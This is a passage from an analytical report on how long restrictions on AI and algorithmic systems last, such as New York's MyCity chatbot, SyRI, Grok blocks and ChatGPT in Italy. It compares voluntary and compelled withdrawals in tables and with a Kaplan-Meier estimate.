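In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who had just succeeded Adams as mayor, was asked for examples of savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He named the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. That is about 0.004% of the gap, and Mamdani presented it more as a sign of careless spending than as a large saving. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It posted a notice on the chatbot's page that the "beta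 test has ended" and directed visitors to its main website.

The reporting contributed to the decision to close the chatbot, but slowly. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the articles and suggested closing the chatbot as a possible way to save money. The mayor who launched it had kept it running despite public criticism. About 22 months later, that criticism gave a successor with no stake in the project a reason to close it.

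Much of the contrast with the exam grades comes from how visible the harm was to the people affected. Hundreds of thousands of pupils could compare their grades with their teachers' expectations on the same morning. A waiter whose employer kept some of the tips would not know that a chatbot had approved it. No group of victims formed, and nobody is known to have sued. Because the chatbot was optional, the city could also use a disclaimer to shift responsibility to its users, which Ofqual could not have done with exam grades.

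### Whether the endings lasted

| System | Use ended | Type of ending | Minimum days off by 5 December 2026 | What did the job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-grading model | 17 August 2020 | Voluntary withdrawal | 2,301 | Teachers' grades, then exams |
| SyRI | 5 February 2020 | Compelled withdrawal | 2,495 | Other fraud investigations, reportedly with an adapted SyRI |
| Visa streaming tool | 7 August 2020 | Requested pause | 2,311 | An interim process, then a new routing tool |
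| MyCity chatbot | By 4 February 2026 | Voluntary withdrawal | 304 | The city's website |

None of the four government systems is known to have returned under its own name, and three have been gone for more than six years. By comparison, Gemini's pictures of people and Apple's news summaries began returning to users after about six months, and ChatGPT reopened in Italy after four weeks.

A government has less reason than a company to bring back a withdrawn system under its original name. Google wanted people to know that Gemini could generate images of people again, because that might attract subscribers. The Home Office had nothing to gain from reviving a tool that campaigners had called racist, and it could sort the same applications with different software. Counting only whether the original system returned therefore makes government withdrawals look more final than they were for the people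 affected.

Governments seem to have resumed these tasks mainly when they still needed them done. England needed grades without exams for only two summers, and New York already had a website that explained its rules. The Dutch state still had to look for benefit fraud, and the Home Office still had a queue of visa applications, so both kept or rebuilt some way of deciding whom to check first. How each system ended explains less, because a court compelled only one of the withdrawals, and that was one of the two cases where something similar reportedly came back.

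The SyRI ruling left a public standard for judging later systems. As in the judgment against South Wales Police, the court faulted the safeguards and not the technology, so its ruling showed the government what a lawful version would need. The notices under the WGS address one of the court's criticisms, whether or not the judgment prompted them. The Home Office's settlement gave visa applicants no comparable standard.

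In its 2021 review of the exam grades, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation was concerned that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash. That may be true of decisions as visible as exam results, but the Home Office's return to automated sorting suggests that public bodies fear a backlash less when the people affected rarely see how the system treated them.

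## How long restrictions last, and whether compulsion matters

The restrictions described so far have lasted from a few days to about seven years. Three studies collected larger sets of stopped systems, but none measured how long the systems stayed off.

### What the studies counted

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that their owners had abandoned, or that critics wanted abandoned, because of harm. To find them, they read every incident posted before 2024 in three public databases, asked experts and searched the web. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40. A product with many customers counted as abandoned if even one had dropped it, as with PredPol, crime-prediction software that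 dozens of US police departments used.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Few explained why, and those who did usually mentioned harm, though Johnson and colleagues suspected unstated reasons such as pressure from shareholders. When a court or regulator had to enforce existing law, the process took much longer, sometimes several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on one case about an algorithm that had cut home care. The timelines show how long critics took to stop a system, but they end when the owner abandons it, so they don't show how long it stayed out of use.

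Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, counted 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts and searched news reports and official documents between February and September 2020. They did not expect the list to be complete. More than half the cases were in North America, and 32 concerned policing or the courts.

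The most common reason was officials' own doubts about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19, including nine in which city councils passed bans. A case could have several reasons. In 18 of the 61 cases the authorities acted pre-emptively, mostly against facial recognition that local police may never have used. For the 12 systems they studied in detail, Redden and colleagues gave the years of use, such as 2016 to 2019 for Australia's "robodebt" scheme, but not the length of any pause.

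Unlike an average of finished cases, a newer count includes only systems with no known return. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries that one of those databases, the AIAAIC Repository, held in October 2025. They found 143 whose recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal", then removed 52, including those in which the owner had brought the system back. That left 91 abandoned systems, or about 4% of the entries. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them, feedback such as public backlash to at least 45, and legal concerns to at least 37. This rule would exclude ChatGPT in Italy and Gemini's pictures of people, because both returned. The count suits a study of why owners give up on systems, but it can't be used to study how long suspensions last.

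### New York City's schools

On 3 January 2023, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. A spokeswoman told Government Technology that the block had begun in December, at schools' request. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own devices and connections.

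The schools chancellor, David Banks, changed course on 18 May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could offer, and promised teachers examples and a toolkit. The block was never total, because schools could request access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported that the city had lifted the ban, but Banks still described the need to request access in the present tense, so some schools may have waited longer. Counting to 18 May, the restriction lasted between 138 and 168 days, depending on when in December it began. Although pupils had no say, it counts as voluntary because no outside authority ordered it.

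Three years later the city restricted AI again, much more broadly. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the city proposed guidelines that left most decisions about pupils' AI use to individual teachers, then withdrew them after a backlash. On 2 September it announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, roughly age 14. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and the moratorium has exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and career courses such as computer science. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for all its pupils. It had also blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and later moved towards allowing it.

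The new limits may be harder to lift than the old one. Groups of parents and teachers campaigned for them in both cities, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback.

### The cases side by side

The tables below show how many days passed before the first group of users got a system back. A plus sign means the restriction was still in place when last checked, so the figure is a minimum. The tables leave out products that had not yet launched, such as Meta AI in the EU and Ring's link with Flock, and pledges that took nothing away from existing customers.

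**Voluntary**

| What was stopped | Who decided | Pressure | Start | End | Days | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | None until after the removal | 7 August 2025 | 9–10 August 2025 | 2–3 | Paying users only |
| Waymo's freeway rides, first pause | Waymo | Cars entering construction zones | 19 May 2026 | 29 July 2026, in Phoenix | 71 | New software |
| ChatGPT in New York City schools | Education department | Requests from schools | December 2022 | 18 May 2023 | 138–168 | Support for teachers |
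| Apple's news summaries | Apple | BBC complaint | 16 January 2025 | 22 July 2025, for testers | 187 | Warnings and user choice |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Google | Users and politicians | 22 February 2024 | 28 August 2024, for subscribers | 188 | New model and limits |
| Meta's Instagram @-mentions | Meta | Users, CAA, SAG-AFTRA | 10 July 2026 | None known by 27 July 2026 | 17+ | None |
| Google Earth image generation | Google | Investigators and journalists | 31 July 2026 | None listed by 30 November 2026 | 122+ | Guardrails promised |
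| MyCity chatbot | New York's mayor | Press reports, budget gap | By 4 February 2026 | Still off | 304+ | None |
| Azure services for an Israeli military unit | Microsoft | Press investigation, employees | 25 September 2025 | In force in October 2026 | 371+ | None stated |
| Facebook's face recognition | Meta | Public concern, earlier lawsuit | November 2021 | Still off | About 1,850+ | None |
| Police use of Amazon's face comparison | Amazon | Protests over policing | 10 June 2020 | In force in May 2026 | 2,161+ | None since 2021 |
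| England's exam-grading model | UK government | Pupils' protests, legal threats | 17 August 2020 | Still off | 2,301+ | None |

**Requested**

| What was stopped | Who decided | Pressure | Start | End | Days | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New DeepSeek downloads in South Korea | DeepSeek | Regulator's recommendation | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 | Revised privacy policy |
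| Grok edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing | X | Several regulators | 14 January 2026 | In force on 12 March 2026 | 57+ | None |
| UK visa streaming tool | Home Office | Court challenge | 7 August 2020 | Still off | 2,311+ | Redesign, then a successor |

**Compelled**

| What was stopped | Who decided | Pressure | Start | End | Days | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
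| Grok in the Philippines | Government | Sexualised images | 16 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | 5 | Promises and a check |
| Grok in Malaysia | Regulator | Sexualised images | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 | Safeguards confirmed |
| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Report of a bypass | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 | New filter, cooperation |
| Grok in Indonesia | Ministry | Sexualised images | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 | Written commitment |
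| Anthropic's products in all US agencies | President | Contract dispute | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 | None; a court blocked the order |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Garante | Data leak, privacy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 | Seven conditions, then two more |
| Meta's AI training in Brazil | ANPD | Privacy, children's data | 2 July 2024 | 30 August 2024 | 59 | Notice and easier opt-out |
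| Replika in Italy | Garante | Risk to children | 2 February 2023 | 22 June 2023 at the earliest | 140 or more | Age barriers, clearer notice |
| Facial recognition by Virginia's local police | Legislature | Civil liberties concerns | 1 July 2021 | 1 July 2022 | 365 | Accuracy test, limits on use |
| Facial recognition by New Orleans police | City council | Secret police use | December 2020 | July 2022 | About 580 | Listed crimes, judge's approval |
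| Live facial recognition in South Wales | Court of Appeal | Lawsuit | 11 August 2020 | By May 2023 | Up to about 1,000 | New guidance and testing |
| Facial recognition in California police body cameras | Legislature | Civil liberties concerns | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2023 | 1,096 | None; the ban expired |
| Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways | DMV | Cars entering construction zones | 11 November 2026 | In force | 24+ | Proof of safe driving |
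| Grok's undressing of Dutch residents | Amsterdam court | Lawsuit | 26 March 2026 | No end reported | 254+ | None |
| Claude in Pentagon systems | Defense Department | Contract dispute | 4 March 2026 | In force | 276+ | None |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Garante | Privacy | 30 January 2025 | Unclear | 674+ if never lifted | None agreed |
| Cruise's driverless cars | DMV | Collision, withheld facts | 24 October 2023 | Never; GM gave up after 413 days | 1,138+ | DMV's satisfaction |
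| SyRI | Hague court | Lawsuit | 5 February 2020 | Still off | 2,495+ | None |
| Facial recognition by San Francisco's agencies | City | Civil liberties concerns | 2019 | Apparently in force | About 7 years+ | None |

### Counting restrictions that have not ended

The average length of finished cases is usually too low an estimate of how long restrictions last, because it leaves out those still in force. Of six cases in the tables, three have ended. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, ChatGPT returned to Italy after 28, and Apple's news summaries returned after 187, an average of 78 days. The other three continue. Waymo's freeway ban has lasted 24 days so far, Google Earth's image tool has been off for 122, and the Pentagon has excluded Claude for 276.

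That average can also rise when a restriction ends. If the Pentagon lifted its exclusion on day 277, the average of finished cases would jump from 78 days to 128, so restrictions would appear to last longer even though one fewer was in force. Treating the three unfinished cases as if they ended on the last day checked doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives them the shortest durations they could have.

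The Kaplan-Meier method was designed to estimate how long things last when some cases have not ended yet. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each unfinished case for as long as researchers followed it, then drops it from the count without assuming that it ended.

The calculation starts with all six restrictions in force. On each day when at least one ends, it takes the share of the cases still being followed that continue past that day, and multiplies it by the previous result:

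*share still restricted = previous share × (1 − number ending that day ÷ number still being followed)*

| Day | What happened | Cases followed until then | Multiply by | Share still restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All six restrictions in force | 6 | – | 100% |
| 19 | Fable 5 returned | 6 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
| 24 | Waymo's count stops | 5 | – | 83.3% |
| 28 | ChatGPT returned to Italy | 4 | 3/4 | 62.5% |
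| 122 | Google Earth's count stops | 3 | – | 62.5% |
| 187 | Apple's summaries returned to testers | 2 | 1/2 | 31.3% |
| 276 | The Pentagon's count stops | 1 | – | 31.3% |

One of the six restrictions ended on day 19, so the estimated share still in force fell to five sixths. Waymo's ban leaves the count on day 24 because nobody knows yet whether it will reach day 25. Removing it does not lower the estimate, but it leaves only four cases with a known status on day 28. ChatGPT's restriction, one of those four, ended that day, which lowers the estimate by a quarter, to five eighths. Google Earth then leaves the count for the same reason as Waymo, so only two cases remain when Apple's summaries return.

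The estimated median duration is 187 days, the first day on which the share of restrictions still in force falls to half or less. The median of the three finished cases is 28 days. The method gives no estimate beyond day 276, when the last case drops out.

This result comes from six hand-picked cases, so it is only an illustration. If Waymo had returned to the freeways on 6 December, after 25 days, the share would have fallen to exactly half on day 28, and the median would have been 28 days instead of 187. The method also assumes that cases with a short record will end at about the same rate as the others did, which would be wrong if, for example, regulators had become stricter by late 2026.

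### Voluntary and compelled restrictions

Applying the same method to the full tables, with Replika counted as ending on day 140, gives an estimated 62% of compelled restrictions still in force after 60 days, compared with 92% of voluntary ones. By day 188 the estimates were close, at 56% for compelled restrictions and 52% for voluntary ones. The compelled figure fell below half at one year, while no voluntary restriction has ended after more than 188 days.

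There is no sign in these cases that compulsion makes a restriction last longer, and in the first two months, systems stopped under compulsion tended to return sooner. Much of that difference probably comes from which systems were stopped. Authorities tend to issue orders against products that companies are keen to sell, such as ChatGPT and Fable 5, and the companies respond within days. Companies and governments more readily give up systems they can do without. Many voluntary decisions, like dropping the exam model, were also meant to be permanent, whereas an emergency order usually lasts only until the company meets its terms.

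The figures for compelled restrictions depend heavily on which cases are grouped together. Excluding the five limits on police facial recognition lowers the median duration from 365 days to 59. The cases also aren't independent, since three of the shortest are blocks on the same chatbot in the same month.

Three requested pauses are too few to compare. They lasted from 72 days, for downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea, to more than six years, for the visa tool, which the Home Office replaced with different software.

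This does not conflict with Johnson and colleagues' finding that courts and regulators are slow, because that finding concerns the time before a system stops. SyRI's opponents waited almost two years for a judgment that has stood for more than six years. Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok within about two weeks of the surge in images and restored access almost as quickly.

### What else might explain the length

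A restriction might end when someone fixes the fault behind it. ChatGPT, Fable 5 and Meta's training in Brazil all resumed after changes that the authority had demanded or accepted. DeepSeek is a strong case against this explanation. It satisfied South Korea's regulator within 72 days, so it could probably have made similar changes for Italy, but it denied that European law applied to it. Some restrictions also ended without a fix, including California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras. The explanation cannot be proved wrong if whatever a company did just before its return counts as the fix. Italy avoided this problem by listing its conditions for ChatGPT in advance, but few other authorities did.

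Who has the power to lift a restriction could also affect how long it lasts. A single agency can act quickly, as Malaysia's regulator and the US Commerce Department did, whereas bringing back SyRI would have required a new law. In three other cases, the ease of lifting the restriction mattered less than whether the people in charge wanted to lift it. Amazon could end its police moratorium by editing its terms of service but has kept it since 2020. Virginia's ban lasted only a year, although lifting it required the legislature to act. The defence secretary could withdraw the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic at any time.

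Narrow restrictions have some tendency to last, perhaps because all sides can tolerate them. The Dutch order on Grok's undressing images has outlasted all three national blocks on the whole chatbot, and the Pentagon's exclusion has outlasted the worldwide suspension of Fable 5. However, Brazil's order against Meta was also narrow, and it ended after 59 days. Some broad restrictions have lasted too. Cruise lost its whole driverless service and never got it back, and SyRI and the exam model were scrapped entirely.

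Continuing demand could explain the quickest return, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within three days. It could also explain the return of facial recognition in New Orleans, where the mayor and police wanted it back. The exam model stayed withdrawn, and nobody needed it once exams resumed. But demand also continued in two cases where a different system met it. Waymo supplied driverless rides after Cruise stopped, and the Home Office built another tool to sort visa applications. Demand helps a particular system return only if nothing else does the job and the people who want it have some influence over whoever can restore it.

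A fixed term gives the most exact prediction of how long a restriction will last. California's body-camera ban lasted exactly the three years its legislators had set, but Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely. This may be because an extension in California needed legislators to agree, while Amazon could decide alone. New York City's one-year moratorium in schools will be another test of whether a fixed term predicts the actual length. A panel of educators, parents, officials and others is due to recommend what should follow, but the city can extend the limits.

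Cases that share an authority or a company are the most informative to compare, because fewer things differ between them. Italy's regulator used the same power against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the US government restricted Anthropic twice within four months. In both pairs, the short restriction ended after the company accepted manageable terms, while the long one has continued because the company rejects what the authority wants. This suggests that how long a restriction lasts depends more on what the company must concede than on whether a fix exists.

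When a company is willing to comply, the length of a restriction also depends on how hard the problem is to fix and how long the company's owner will pay for the work. Waymo accepts California's authority and has good reason to want to return to freeways, but at the end of November it still had no final remedy for the fault. Cruise was also willing to meet the DMV's terms, but its owner gave up before it had done so.

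### Missing cases

These comparisons all rely on cases that became well known. Johnson and colleagues needed enough coverage to build timelines, and Redden and colleagues deliberately looked for cases that were easy to find publicly. Both samples therefore favour large companies, English-speaking countries and disputes that journalists covered.

Chappidi and Singh found different reasons for abandoning AI systems when they searched an incident database and when they surveyed people who build or manage such systems. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments in the database but to only 3 of the 17 cases in the survey, where technical difficulties, cost and office politics were much more common. The survey was small, and five of its cases were systems that were still in use but that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Even so, the difference suggests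 that organisations drop many systems for mundane reasons that never reach the news.

Complaints that changed nothing are even harder to find. Sixteen of the 40 systems Johnson and colleagues studied were still in use, but each had faced a campaign prominent enough to document. A customer who writes to a company and gets no reply leaves no public record. Contributors to the database may never learn what happened to a system after the first reports, so the 4% of entries that ended in abandonment can't be treated as a success rate for complaints. Without a count of failed complaints, nobody can say how likely a complaint is to get a system switched off.

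Official records do not supply the missing information. Frimpong (2026) points out in *AI Debris* that industry-specific regulators do not track when organisations retire AI systems. Redden and colleagues found that most governments did not even publish a list of the systems they were using.

The recorded durations have two sources of error. Old restrictions are easier to find if they lasted, so the cases from 2020 probably include too few short pauses. The start of a restriction also tends to get more attention than its end. Banks counted more than 1,000 news articles after New York blocked ChatGPT. It is unclear whether Italy ever lifted its order against DeepSeek, and some other restrictions listed as still in force may have ended without being reported.
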